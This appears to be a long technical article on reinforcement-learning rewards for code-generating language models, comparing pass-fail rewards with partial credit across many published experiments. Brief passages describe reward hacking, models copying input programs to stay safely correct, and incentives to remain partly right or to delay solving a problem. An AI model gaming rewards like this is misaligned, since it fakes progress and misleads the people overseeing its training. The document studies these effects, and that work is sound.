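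To calculate the update, the trainer takes each threshold in turn and divides one unit of credit equally among the samples that exceed it. The earlier group of four median programs had pass rates of 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.4. The third and fourth exceed every threshold below 0.4, so each gets 0.2 from that range. Only the third exceeds the thresholds from 0.4 to 0.6, so it gets another 0.2. The credits are 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.2, and subtracting their mean gives advantages of −0.15, −0.15, +0.25 and +0.05. The best program gets five times the advantage of the second best, compared with about 2.3 times under GRPO with the pass-rate reward.

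This weighting should also reduce how strongly training favors a partly correct program. In the example with rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, only the correct program exceeds the thresholds from 0.6 upwards. With exact gradients, TailRL would immediately raise the correct program's score and lower that of the partly correct one. With 16 samples, TailRL has the same limitation as MaxRL, because a correct program that never appears in a group can't receive any credit.

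Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested TailRL on tasks that included making existing code run faster. GRPO and RLOO collapsed to copying the program they were given, which is presumably a safe choice because the copy stays correct, though it runs no faster. With TailRL, the best of 1,024 samples ran 7.7 times as fast. The reward was based on speed rather than the share of tests passed, so the result doesn't establish that TailRL would improve training with pass rates as the reward.

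## How much information a pass or a fail carries

When a model almost never succeeds, the result of a test run is nearly certain in advance, so running the program reveals little. Information theory measures how much in bits. A result that had probability q carries −log₂ q bits, so a fair coin toss carries 1 bit and a rarer result carries more. With success probability p, the average over passes and fails is the entropy

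h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

| Success probability p | Bits from a pass | Bits from a fail | Average bits per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.0014 | 0.011 |

When the probability of passing, p, is 0.001, a single pass carries about 10 bits, but 999 samples in 1,000 fail, and each failure carries almost no information. A thousand samples together carry about 11 bits on average, slightly more than being given one correct program would provide. The average information per sample also falls towards 0 as p approaches 1.

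These figures are upper limits. If the text of a program already shows that it won't compile, its failure carries no information at all.

### One result after ten thousand tokens

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared the information in a pass or fail with that in pre-training, where a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A partly trained model can already guess much of the text, so Ord estimates that about 3 bits per token are left to learn for most of pre-training.

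A pass-fail reward provides at most 1 bit for a whole answer. Ord assumes that answers are at least 10,000 tokens long, since DeepSeek-R1 used 12,000 to 23,000 on competition mathematics. For long software tasks, he assumes about a million. The reward therefore provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, or 0.000001 for long software tasks, which is 30,000 or 3 million times less than in pre-training. These ratios assume that the probability of passing, p, is 0.5. At p = 0.01, they are twelve times larger.

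The 3 bits are the weakest part of the estimate. Ord checked the figure by dividing the storage space in GPT-4's parameters by the number of tokens in its training data, which also gave about 3 bits. Dwarkesh Patel made the same division for Llama 3 70B in a 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, and got 0.07. Both figures count all the available space, whether or not the model has used it. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) cites a finding that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, the figure for Llama 3 would be about 0.009 bits per token. That is still about 90 times the limit for a pass-fail reward on a 10,000-token answer, so the gap is probably real, though much smaller than Ord's figures suggest.

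The gap is widest for an untrained model. If the answer is one token out of 100,000 and the model guesses at random, seeing the right token carries 16.6 bits, but the result of one guess carries about 0.0002 on average. If every tenfold rise in p, the chance of guessing correctly, also takes the same amount of computing, as the usual scaling laws for pre-training would suggest, the model spends three fifths of its training below p = 0.01, where a result carries at most 0.081 bits on average. Developers avoid most of this low-information stage by pre-training the model and then choosing problems that it sometimes solves.

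### What the tests contribute to the gradient

*LoRA Without Regret* claims more generally that a policy gradient method learns at most a constant number of bits per episode, however long the sampled answer is. An episode here is one sampled answer and its reward. The proof starts from the update for one sampled answer y, which is the advantage A multiplied by ∇log P(y).

The update depends on the tests only through A, since ∇log P(y) depends only on the model and the sampled program. The update therefore can't carry more information about the tests than A does. If A can take B different values, it carries at most log₂ B bits, which is 1 bit for a binary reward with a fixed baseline. For a group of 16 programs with binary rewards, the limit is 16 bits.

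Once the program is fixed, a binary reward can produce only two versions of the gradient, one for a pass and one for a fail, so the reward contributes at most one bit even though the gradient has billions of entries. Suppose a model writes a median function but leaves out the sort. The program fails the tests for the median, and it would also fail tests for `median_high`. If the other samples in the group also get the same rewards under both suites, the update is identical for every parameter, although the two tasks need different programs.

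The vector adds knowledge from earlier training, which determines how one result changes the probability of every other program, including programs for problems that aren't in the group. This knowledge can't identify which token made a program fail, although averaging over many samples can gradually do so.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Probe with Participation Trophies* how much the effect of random rewards can depend on the model. They assigned rewards by coin toss and proved that such rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. They trained saved versions of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, on school arithmetic. One version, saved at the end of general pre-training, gained 79.5 percentage points on average with correct rewards and 4.3 with random ones. Another version, which had trained on 5 billion more tokens of carefully selected text, gained 26.8 points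 on average with random rewards, because four of its eight runs reached between 59 and 77.5 percent.

Over twelve versions from that later stage, the average change with random rewards ranged from an 11.8-point loss to that 26.8-point gain. A rise in accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much the model learned from the tests.

Thinking Machines used this count of bits to predict how many parameters reinforcement learning needs to change. Its researchers trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 samples each, which yields at most 320,000 bits. They used LoRA, which freezes the original network and trains a small set of added parameters called an adapter. The smallest standard adapter for their 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million parameters, and training it worked as well as training the whole network. This fits the prediction, although a small adapter could also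 suffice for reasons unrelated to the number of bits.

*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes a more direct test, in which a small network had to memorize a hidden number between 1 and N. When the trainer supplied the number, learning took two episodes for every N tested. With a reward only for an exact match, it took 19 episodes for N = 10, 129 for N = 100 and 599 for N = 500. The paper counts each guess as 1 bit, but then seven guesses would be enough to find one number among 100, which takes 6.6 bits. A guess that succeeds with probability p = 0.01 carries 0.081 bits, which suggests about 82 guesses, much closer to the measured 129. The task is also unusually hard to learn from, because a wrong guess reveals almost nothing about the other numbers, whereas in code generation two programs may share most of their code.

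The limit comes from using a single pass-fail reward per episode, not from reinforcement learning itself. Thinking Machines points out that an algorithm could learn much more from each episode by predicting what it observes. A failed test run can produce a wrong value or an error message, and a binary reward discards both. A separate pass-fail judgement on every token could also provide up to one bit per token.

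### Why so few bits can be enough

In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on problems that involve filtering and counting integers. Each run used 19,200 samples with binary rewards, so the rewards carried at most 19,200 bits, or 2.4 kilobytes. Training on problems of mixed difficulty raised accuracy on new problems from 67.3 to 78.8 percent.

One explanation is that the few bits from passes and fails all concern the goal, whereas most of what a model learns from predicting text concerns wording that doesn't affect whether an answer is right. Pre-training has already given the model most of the necessary skills, so a small correction is enough. This would also explain why the method fails with a weak starting model, which needs a much larger correction. Ord makes a related guess that reinforcement learning teaches narrow skills in depth, while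 pre-training provides breadth.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from very small updates. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school mathematics problems through an adapter with 13 trainable parameters (208 bits). Accuracy rose from 76 to 91 percent with GRPO, but only to 83 percent with supervised training on worked solutions. With 120 parameters, GRPO reached 95 percent and supervised training 84 percent. Morris and colleagues argue that supervised training has to store both relevant and irrelevant details, while with rewards, features that affect success add up over many samples and the rest cancel out.

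The untrained model scored 76 percent here but 88.2 percent on these problems in another evaluation in the same paper, so some of that gain may come from putting answers in the right format.

If training on every token obscures the useful signal, then fine-tuning a model on its own successful samples should work worse than GRPO. Chaudhry found that fine-tuning on correct samples from the starting model gave accuracies 8 to 11 points lower than GRPO on the same problems, even after a search for the best settings. Assigning rewards by coin toss lowered accuracy to 47.7 percent in a single run, so the information about correctness did matter here.

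However, *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found almost no gap on mathematics problems between GRPO and fine-tuning on only the correct samples, with new samples drawn from the current model in every round. With limits on the size of each update, this fine-tuning averaged 56.1 percent, compared with 56.3 for GRPO. With a smaller Llama model, the figures were 27.6 and 28.4 percent.

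The mathematics supports the second result. With rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, only the successes contribute to a policy gradient update, so the update is the same as fine-tuning on fresh successes, including their irrelevant tokens. The model also wrote the text itself, so the pass-fail results are the only outside information either method receives.

The gap Chaudhry found must have other causes, such as old samples or the lack of failures to learn from. On one set of problems, three rounds of fresh sampling recovered 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap, whereas GRPO drew fresh samples at each of its 300 steps. The relevance of the bits may well explain why rewards can beat training on text by other authors, but it doesn't explain why GRPO would beat training on a model's own successes.

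### More bits without a direction

The binary reward carries few bits and gives no information about where the code needs repair or how to change it. Partial credit can add bits without providing either kind of information.

A pass rate over ten tests has eleven possible values, so it can carry up to log₂ 11 ≈ 3.46 bits. Suppose a model writes each of the five faulty median programs equally often. The binary reward is always 0 and carries no information. The pass rates are all different, so each one carries log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits and identifies the program exactly. In a group with one of each, GRPO would give these advantages:

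| Program | Pass rate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| First even-branch index one too high | 0.6 | +1.5 |
| Odd-branch index one too low | 0.4 | +0.5 |
| Always 5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Sorting left out | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Both index errors | 0 | −1.5 |

The constant program again ranks above the one that only needs a sort. Entropy doesn't reveal this problem because it depends only on how often each reward occurs, not on which program receives it. If the constant program got 0.6 and the program with the wrong even-branch index got 0.3, the reward's entropy would still be 2.32 bits. A reward set by a fair coin toss would also have 1 bit of entropy, the maximum for a binary reward, but would carry no information about correctness.

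Conversely, a single bit can give a direction. Unlike the pass rate, a message of only "too low" or "too high" would show which way to move the odd-branch index. Ord similarly argues that a 32-bit graded reward could in theory carry 32 bits of information, but a model may be able to extract only a few useful ones.

In the hidden-number test, a reward based on distance from the right number carried more bits than the exact-match reward but did much worse. With the distance reward, the learner needed 7,004 episodes for N = 10 and had not succeeded after 10,000 for the larger ranges. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* attributes this to reward hacking, in which a learner collects reward without doing the task. That explanation seems doubtful because the right number earns the highest reward. The training set-up may be the cause instead.

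A larger comparison also found no simple benefit from more bits. In *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 student project at Stanford, Gernitis compared three rewards for training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The first scored the final answer, the second used another model to score every line of reasoning, and the third scored every token by how likely a stronger model was to write it. Accuracy started at 37.5 percent and reached about 52 percent with the first reward and 43 percent with the third. With the second, it peaked at about 48 percent and then fell to 0, as the model wrote more and more steps and stopped giving answers.

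The smallest adapter did about as well as full training under all three rewards, so the number of bits didn't predict the number of parameters needed either. But each run had only 1,600 samples, which may be too few to use the full capacity of even that adapter.

Detailed feedback helps greatly when it rewards the right behavior. Thinking Machines Lab first trained an 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, then used the result as a teacher to grade every token written by a fresh copy of the original model. The copy reached the teacher's level on competition mathematics in fewer than 10 updates, while the first run took 70, and it used 50 to 100 times less computing. Part of the saving came from shorter samples and smaller batches. The copy also benefited from the first run, which had already used pass-fail results over its 70 updates to find the behavior that the teacher's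 grades rewarded.

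## Training experiments that compare 0/1 rewards with partial credit

A pass rate can carry more bits than a 0/1 reward, but that doesn't show whether the extra information leads a model to correct programs. Training the same model twice on the same problems and changing only the reward tests this directly.

Li and colleagues ran four such pairs. Two of their three models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B, reason at length before they answer, and the third, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, does not. All three trained on the same 3,521 competitive programming problems from two public collections, LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset. Each run made 768 updates, each using 64 problems with 16 samples per problem. A run therefore produced about 786,000 programs and went through the training set about fourteen times. The runs had no penalty for drifting from the starting model, so when all 16 samples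 for a problem received the same reward, they had no effect on the update.

Afterwards, the researchers drew 16 programs for each of 403 new problems. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples passes every test. Pass@1 is the average success probability, and pass@16 is the share of problems that the model solved at least once in sixteen attempts. These are the percentages:

| Model and training method | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate |
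|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

On single answers, three of the four pairs are practically tied. With GRPO, the DeepSeek model scored 40.6 percent under the binary reward and 40.9 percent under the pass-rate reward, a difference of about one problem in 403. Only Qwen3-4B shows a clear gap, scoring 46.4 percent under the binary reward and 44.2 percent under the pass-rate reward. With sixteen attempts, the binary reward leads in all four pairs, by 1.7 to 2.3 points.

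That consistency suggests a small real advantage, but the evidence is weak. Li and colleagues report no repeats with other random seeds, and the four pairs share the same test problems. In their comparison of the DeepSeek runs with GRPO, the binary run alone solved 15 test problems and the pass-rate run alone solved eight. If the two rewards were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five.

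The same two runs agreed on 97 percent of the training problems. Both solved 2,650 and neither solved 774. Only one run solved each of the other 97, and these split almost evenly, 52 to 45. The run with partial credit did not solve a separate set of hard problems that the binary-reward run had missed, even though partial credit should help most where full passes are rare.

### An early lead that fades

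The one clear benefit of the pass-rate reward was faster improvement early in training for the DeepSeek model with GRPO, though the run with the binary reward later caught up.

The early lead was much smaller with RLOO ("REINFORCE leave-one-out"), which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If two programs in a group of 16 pass a tenth of the tests and the others pass none, RLOO gives those two an advantage of about 0.09, compared with 0.93 if they had passed everything. GRPO, which does divide, gives them 2.65 in either case. Li and colleagues suggest that this amplification produced the faster start, since full passes are scarce early on.

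They also tried two ways to keep the early benefit without its possible drawbacks. One gave harder tests more weight, following Xiaomi's MiMo model. To estimate difficulty, they ran programs from three models on every test and sorted each problem's tests into easy, medium and hard. The DeepSeek model then reached 40.4 percent on single answers and 55.3 percent with sixteen attempts, slightly below the binary run on both. The details of MiMo's reward aren't public, so their version may not be a faithful copy.

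The other variant used the pass-rate reward for the first 256 updates and the binary reward for the remaining 512. It reached 40.6 and 57.8 percent, compared with 40.6 and 57.6 percent for the binary reward throughout, so the faster start made almost no difference to the final scores. Li and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to updates from different partly correct programs largely canceling out. Starting with the pass-rate reward may matter more on problems that the model initially never solves.

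Mistral AI had already reported a similar result in *Magistral* (2025), its account of training a reasoning model. The company replaced the pass-fail reward for code with the fraction of tests passed. Training discarded far less data, because fewer groups had identical rewards. But after 250 steps the model scored about 2 percent lower on LiveCodeBench than one trained with the pass-fail reward.

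### Credit for passing the smaller tests

A pass rate counts all tests equally, although they often check different things. In competitive programming, small inputs mostly check a program's logic, while large inputs also check its speed. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) based partial credit on this difference.

The experiments used a 32-billion-parameter model and two graded rewards. The stepped reward gives a program one sixth of a point for passing all tests with inputs of up to 100 characters, two sixths for passing all those with up to 1,000 characters, and so on, up to a full point for passing everything. The continuous reward depends on the logarithm of the length of the shortest input on which the program fails. A program whose shortest failing input is 5,000 characters long gets 0.33 from the stepped reward and about 0.42 from the continuous one.

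Neither reward improved the final share of problems solved. Both rewards rose more smoothly during training, but the models ended with the same trade-off that Zheng and colleagues had found with pass-fail rewards, and the continuous version was slightly worse.

They had found that trade-off by training separate models with pass-fail rewards of different strictness. The loosest reward checked only inputs shorter than 100 characters, and the strictest checked every input. The looser rewards are a form of partial credit, since they can give a full point to a program that fails the larger tests. On hard problems, looser rewards led to more programs that ran out of time or memory, and stricter rewards led to more wrong answers. The share of problems solved stayed nearly the same.

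One problem, about horizontal bars falling through a grid, shows how the trade-off arises. The models trained with the loosest and strictest rewards both started with a fast method that gave wrong answers. The first then switched to a slow step-by-step simulation and solved the problem in all five attempts, while the second kept adjusting the fast method and failed all five. Another problem asked for a very large palindrome divisible by a given number. The model trained with the loosest reward submitted a slow search that timed out every time, while the one trained with the strictest reward found a fast algorithm in one of its five attempts.

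Zheng and colleagues argue that the formula for partial credit matters little, because no formula shows why a program failed. To test a richer signal, they added prompts that contained a failed program and a summary of its test results, and trained the model to write a better one. A control run used the same number of extra attempts without that information. On all of LiveCodeBench, single-answer accuracy was 62.6 percent with the failure information and 61.2 percent in the control. On the hard problems, the figures were 30.9 and 30.8 percent. The model became better at repairing failed programs, but the effect on first attempts was small and less consistent in other settings.

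### Correcting for the number of easy tests

The best evidence for partial credit comes from *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), whose method changes the pass rate considerably. The method starts from the observation that most tests in a typical suite are easy. Programs were sampled from Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, before it was trained. On 53 percent of the problems in the TACO collection, more than 90 percent of the tests were each passed by over 80 percent of the programs.

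When the reward is the fraction of tests passed, many easy tests can outweigh a few hard ones. One example has 100 easy tests, which 95 percent of programs pass, and 10 hard ones, which 20 percent pass. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, for a pass rate of 0.82. Program B passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones, for a pass rate of 0.50. The reward therefore favors A, even though only B has made progress on the hard tests.

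Giving each hard test more weight may not be enough. Wang and colleagues start with a weight of e^(−2ρ), where ρ is the share of sampled programs that pass a test. Each easy test here gets a weight of 0.15 and each hard one 0.67, but program A still scores higher, by 13.5 to 10.85. They therefore also divide each weight by the approximate number of tests with a similar ρ. The 100 easy tests then have a total weight of 0.15 and the 10 hard tests a total of 0.67, so program B scores higher, by 0.41 to 0.135.

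The distortion comes from easy tests that some programs fail, especially when one mistake makes a program fail many of them at once, as a wrong odd-branch index does in the median example. The correction would reduce the influence of tests that fail together in this way. They describe the problem as easy tests inflating the average reward, but a test that every program passes does no harm, because it cancels out of the advantages.

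The complete method adds this corrected partial credit to a reward for passing every test. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 7,400 problems from TACO, with 32 problems per update and 10 samples for each. In their main experiments, the model could make up to four attempts at a problem and saw the test results after each. These are the percentages of problems solved on three of the benchmarks:

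| Reward | BigCodeBench-Hard | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, with GRPO | 43.3 | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| Pass rate alone | 43.5 | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| Difficulty weights alone | 41.6 | 30.3 | 35.2 |
| Corrected weights alone | 45.2 | 31.1 | 37.6 |
| Full-pass reward alone, without GRPO's division | 44.3 | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Corrected weights and full-pass reward | 45.7 | 33.1 | 40.4 |

The complete method beats binary GRPO on all three, by 8.8 points on the Codeforces problems. About 3 of those points remain when the partial credit is removed, so they must come from the other changes, which are not dividing by the standard deviation and giving slightly less reward to solutions that need more attempts. The corrected partial credit accounts for the other 6 or so.

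The ordinary pass rate did no better here than in the experiments by Li and colleagues. Used alone, it scored 2 points below binary GRPO on Codeforces and about 5 points below the full-pass reward without GRPO's division. Adding it to the full-pass reward raised the Codeforces result by at most about one point. The correction for easy tests therefore mattered much more than partial credit itself.

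The share of groups with identical rewards doesn't explain these results either. With binary rewards, 60 to 70 percent of groups typically had identical rewards and so produced no update. The new method kept that share below 25 percent for most of training. Using the ordinary pass rate as the reward also reduced it substantially, but the resulting models solved fewer Codeforces problems than those trained with the binary reward.

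Part of the gain may come from judging each attempt separately. The full-pass reward gives one result to a whole series of attempts, whereas partial credit rewards each attempt for its own test results. This distinction disappeared when the model trained and answered with only one attempt. Partial credit then led binary GRPO by an average of 1.3 points across six benchmark results, compared with 3.1 points when the model had several attempts.

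### Learning to stay partly right

Partial credit can also go wrong in a new way when a model gets repeated attempts. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to revise their programs after seeing a failed test. The main reward was the pass rate on hidden tests, whose results the models didn't see. The researchers found that rewarding continuous pass rates led models to keep writing partly correct programs.

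A simple calculation shows why a pass-rate reward can encourage this. Suppose a program passes 90 percent of the hidden tests, so leaving it alone earns 0.9. Rewriting it with a different algorithm has a 50 percent chance of passing every test and a 50 percent chance of passing only half. The expected reward for rewriting is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so training would favor leaving the program as it is. With a binary reward, leaving it alone earns 0 and rewriting earns 0.5 on average. The pass-rate case resembles the theorem in which a middling answer gains probability and delays learning of the best one.

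Chen and colleagues nevertheless obtained large gains with a reward that combined the pass rate with other terms. They also filtered the training material. A separate version of each model made a series of up to three attempts at each problem, and they kept only the series that contained at least one fully correct program and at least one that was not. The model then trained on writing the next program from a point within one of these series. A similar model had therefore fully solved every problem in the training set, which should make training less likely to stall at partial success.

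After eight revisions, Qwen3-8B solved 38.5 percent of a set of LiveCodeBench problems, up from 32.3 percent before training. The other model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, rose from 22.7 to 31.7 percent. The main experiments don't include a matching run with a binary reward, so neither gain isolates the effect of the reward.

Chen and colleagues also compared their results with those in *Beyond Binary*. After three revisions, their version of Qwen3-8B solved 34.9 percent of the LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 33.1 percent for the corrected partial credit and 30.5 percent for binary GRPO. On the first attempt, their model solved 26.8 percent, less than the other two at 29.1 and 28.4 percent. They caution that the training data and settings differed, so the comparison can't show which reward is better.

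### Faulty tests and rewards that need no tests

A pass-fail reward depends on every test being correct. If one test in a suite of 40 has the wrong expected output, a correct program passes the other 39 and gets a binary reward of 0 but a pass-rate reward of 0.975. Only a program that reproduces the error can earn a binary reward of 1.

*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) supports this argument for partial credit. Rewarding partial test results led to better LiveCodeBench scores than a 0/1 reward with several different training suites. It also helped when the researchers skipped filtering out faulty tests, so that more correct programs failed. Some of the disagreement between studies could therefore come from the quality of their tests. Li and colleagues used LeetCode tests that the dataset's creators had checked against known solutions,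 which leaves less room for partial credit to help in this way.

Other researchers have looked for graded rewards that don't come from tests. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion language models, which produce a whole program by filling in and refining masked text over several passes. On difficult problems, these models initially wrote almost no correct programs, so rewards from running tests stayed near zero. They replaced the test rewards with the score from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code for likely errors and poor style without running it.

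A model called DiffuCoder improved with this reward. A problem counted as solved only if three separate samples all passed. The model solved 67.1 percent of HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, compared with 53.9 percent after training on test results. On LiveCodeBench, the gain was much smaller, from 14.9 to 15.5 percent.

The HumanEval result may have little to do with finding errors. Training with a reward that checked only whether code could be extracted from the answer gave a score of 65.2 percent, almost as high as with Pylint. The comparison also can't show whether a binary reward works better than a pass rate, because Ouyang and colleagues describe their test-based reward as binary in one place and as a pass rate in another. It does show that, at least for these models, a reward can vary usefully when test results don't.

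*FLARE* (2026) tested graded rewards on a different kind of task, changing an existing software project over many steps. A second trained model judged the work, and the reward added its scores to the final pass-fail result. This improved performance on all four benchmarks compared with using the pass-fail result alone, by 2.8 points on one. Both runs used the same starting model, training data, number of samples and optimizer. The judge can use what it has learned about good and bad steps, so its scores may contain information that a count of passed tests lacks.

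Mohammadi Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila (2026), in *Prompt Optimization for LLM Code Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small agent to improve the task descriptions given to three code-writing models, which were left unchanged. At each step, the agent could keep the description, change some of its words or have another model rewrite it. The agent learned more slowly and less steadily with a binary reward than with partial credit.

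Mohammadi Esfahani and colleagues give no figures for the binary version, so the size of the difference is unclear. Their graded reward also subtracted 1 point if a program passed no tests and 2 points if it couldn't run, while the binary reward was 0 in both cases. The penalties alone could have helped the agent avoid bad descriptions.

Their reward has the same weakness as the rewriting example. An episode ends as soon as a program passes every test, and the agent's total is the sum of its rewards up to that point. Solving the problem immediately earns 1 point, but three steps at a pass rate of 0.9 earn 2.7. The agent still solved more problems than one that chose its actions at random, so this incentive to delay didn't prevent it from learning. However, it had only three possible actions, which made its task much simpler than writing a whole program.

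### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between these experiments comes from the form of partial credit they used. In experiments by Mistral AI, Li and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues, rewarding the share of tests passed did not consistently beat the binary reward. The clearest gains came from rewards that corrected for easy tests or used another model's judgement, and both kinds kept a separate reward for full success.

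The difficulty weights that Li and colleagues tried don't contradict this, because the team set them before training and didn't correct for the number of similar tests. Wang and colleagues recalculated their weights from each new group of samples. Without the correction for similar tests, even these weights gave mixed results, with a gain on Codeforces and a loss on BigCodeBench-Hard.

Model strength is a less convincing explanation. Both studies trained Qwen3-4B, but the pass-rate reward lowered its single-answer accuracy by 2.2 points in one, while the corrected reward raised its average score by 3.5 points in the other. The weakest model in the first study, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, also gained nothing on average from the pass-rate reward, although a weaker model should have more trouble finding full passes.

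GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't explain the missing benefit either. It probably strengthened the early lead of the pass-rate reward, but the final results were just as close under RLOO, which omits the division. In *Beyond Binary*, restoring the division lowered the full method's Codeforces result from 40.4 to 38.1 percent, still well above binary GRPO.

Training length could matter more. The lead in *Beyond Binary* appeared after about 80 updates, or roughly 25,600 series of attempts. Li and colleagues had sampled that many programs by update 25 of 768, so a late result in one study could be an early one in the other. A longer run might have narrowed the gap between the corrected reward and binary GRPO. But the plain pass rate was already behind on Codeforces in the shorter experiment, so it doesn't always lead early in training.

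Neither Li and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report repeated training runs for their main comparisons, so small differences in their results are also unreliable. The 6-point gap on Codeforces is less likely to be due to chance than a gap of 1 or 2 points, particularly since the complete method also led on the other benchmarks. The results for the plain pass rate are too close to show that it does lasting harm, but they give little reason to expect a lasting benefit when the model already solves many of its training problems.

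## Measurements of where partial-credit updates point

When every sample for a problem fails, a binary reward produces no update, while a pass-rate reward usually produces one. Yet Li and colleagues got nearly the same final scores with both rewards. To find out why, they measured whether the extra updates made a correct program more likely.

### One small update and a reference program

The measurements used a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from early in a GRPO run with the pass-rate reward. They covered 392 problems on which none of the model's 16 samples passed every test but a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, could write a program that did. That program is the reference, y*, and the GRPO model never trained on it.

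The method comes from Ren and Sutherland's *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2024), which examines how training on one example changes a model's predictions on others. Li and colleagues computed the GRPO advantages Aᵢ for a group and took one step of small size η:

θ′ = θ + η Σ Aᵢ ∇log P(yᵢ)

They then compared the reference's log-probability before and after the step:

Δ = log P′(y*) − log P(y*),

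where P′ is the updated policy. A positive Δ means that the update made the reference more likely.

For a small step, Δ ≈ η Σ Aᵢcᵢ, where cᵢ is the inner product of ∇log P(yᵢ) and ∇log P(y*). This number measures alignment. It is positive if making sample i more likely also makes the reference more likely. GRPO's advantages have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so for a group of N programs the sum simplifies to

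Δ ≈ η × N × (correlation of reward with alignment) × (standard deviation of alignment).

The update therefore helps the reference only if programs with higher rewards also tend to have higher alignment.

### Groups with and without a correct program

Li and colleagues compared four conditions on the same problems and samples:

| Reward | Programs in the group | Change in the reference's log-probability |
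|---|---|---|
| Binary | 16 failures | Exactly 0 |
| Pass rate | 16 failures | Concentrated near 0 |
| Binary | 16 failures and a rewritten reference | Clearly more positive |
| Pass rate | 16 failures and a rewritten reference | Clearly more positive |

The update in the second row changes the model but has little effect on the reference. Small advantages don't explain this near-zero result, because GRPO scales advantages to the same standard deviation in every group whose rewards differ. By the formula above, either the pass rate hardly correlates with alignment, or all the failures are about equally aligned with the reference.

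For the last two rows, Li and colleagues rewrote the reference without changing its behavior, to avoid training on the exact text whose probability they measured. Under the binary reward, the rewritten program is the only pass among 17, so its advantage is 4 and each failure's is −0.25. A rewritten copy is bound to be closely aligned with the original, so a positive shift was almost certain. The shift confirms that the probe can detect movement towards the reference, but adding an independently written correct program would have been a harder test.

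The size of the shift may also be unrepresentative. The model had not written a correct program in 16 attempts, so the added text probably contains tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and such tokens have larger gradients. A correct program sampled from the model might produce a smaller shift.

### Failures that push in opposite directions

Li and colleagues next applied the update from one sample at a time, θ + ηAᵢ∇log P(yᵢ), and measured the change in the reference's probability. On 20 randomly chosen problems, many groups contained both samples whose updates raised this probability and samples whose updates lowered it. They conclude that these effects largely cancel, which explains the near-zero result for whole groups.

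Mixed signs are weaker evidence of conflict than they seem, because programs can differ in sign even when all are equally close to the reference. Suppose all 16 failures have the same positive alignment with the reference, perhaps because they all read the input in the same way. Programs with positive advantages then raise the reference's probability, those with negative advantages lower it, and the effects sum to exactly 0. The total for the group is therefore more informative than the signs of the individual effects.

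However, penalizing a program that is almost right can make the reference less likely. Suppose the median program that lacks only the call to `sorted` gets an advantage of −1. If the model includes the call half the time, the penalty raises the reference's log-probability by 0.25η at that choice. But the penalty also applies to the program's correct choices. Each two-way choice that the model gets right 80 percent of the time lowers the reference's log-probability by 0.04η, if the same scores control that choice in both programs. Seven such choices lower it by 0.28η, which is more than the 0.25η gain.

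This also happens with binary rewards. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, applied one GRPO update at a time on math problems where only some of eight sampled answers were correct. The log-probability of the correct answers sometimes barely rose or even fell. The changes were smallest when the wrong answers were nearly correct, or correct but in the wrong format. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) derives a similar result for models that use search tools, and finds that the harm grows when the model gives the wrong answer a low probability.

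Part of the reason is that softmax probabilities must sum to 1, so lowering one output's probability raises others. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect", in which penalizing an unlikely output mostly benefits the output that is already most likely. Suppose three outputs, each with its own score, have probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 percent. A gradient step of size 1 against the third changes them to about 95.6, 4.3 and 0.2 percent. If the second output is the correct program, its probability falls by about half even though a different output was penalized.

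### A slow program ahead of a more useful one

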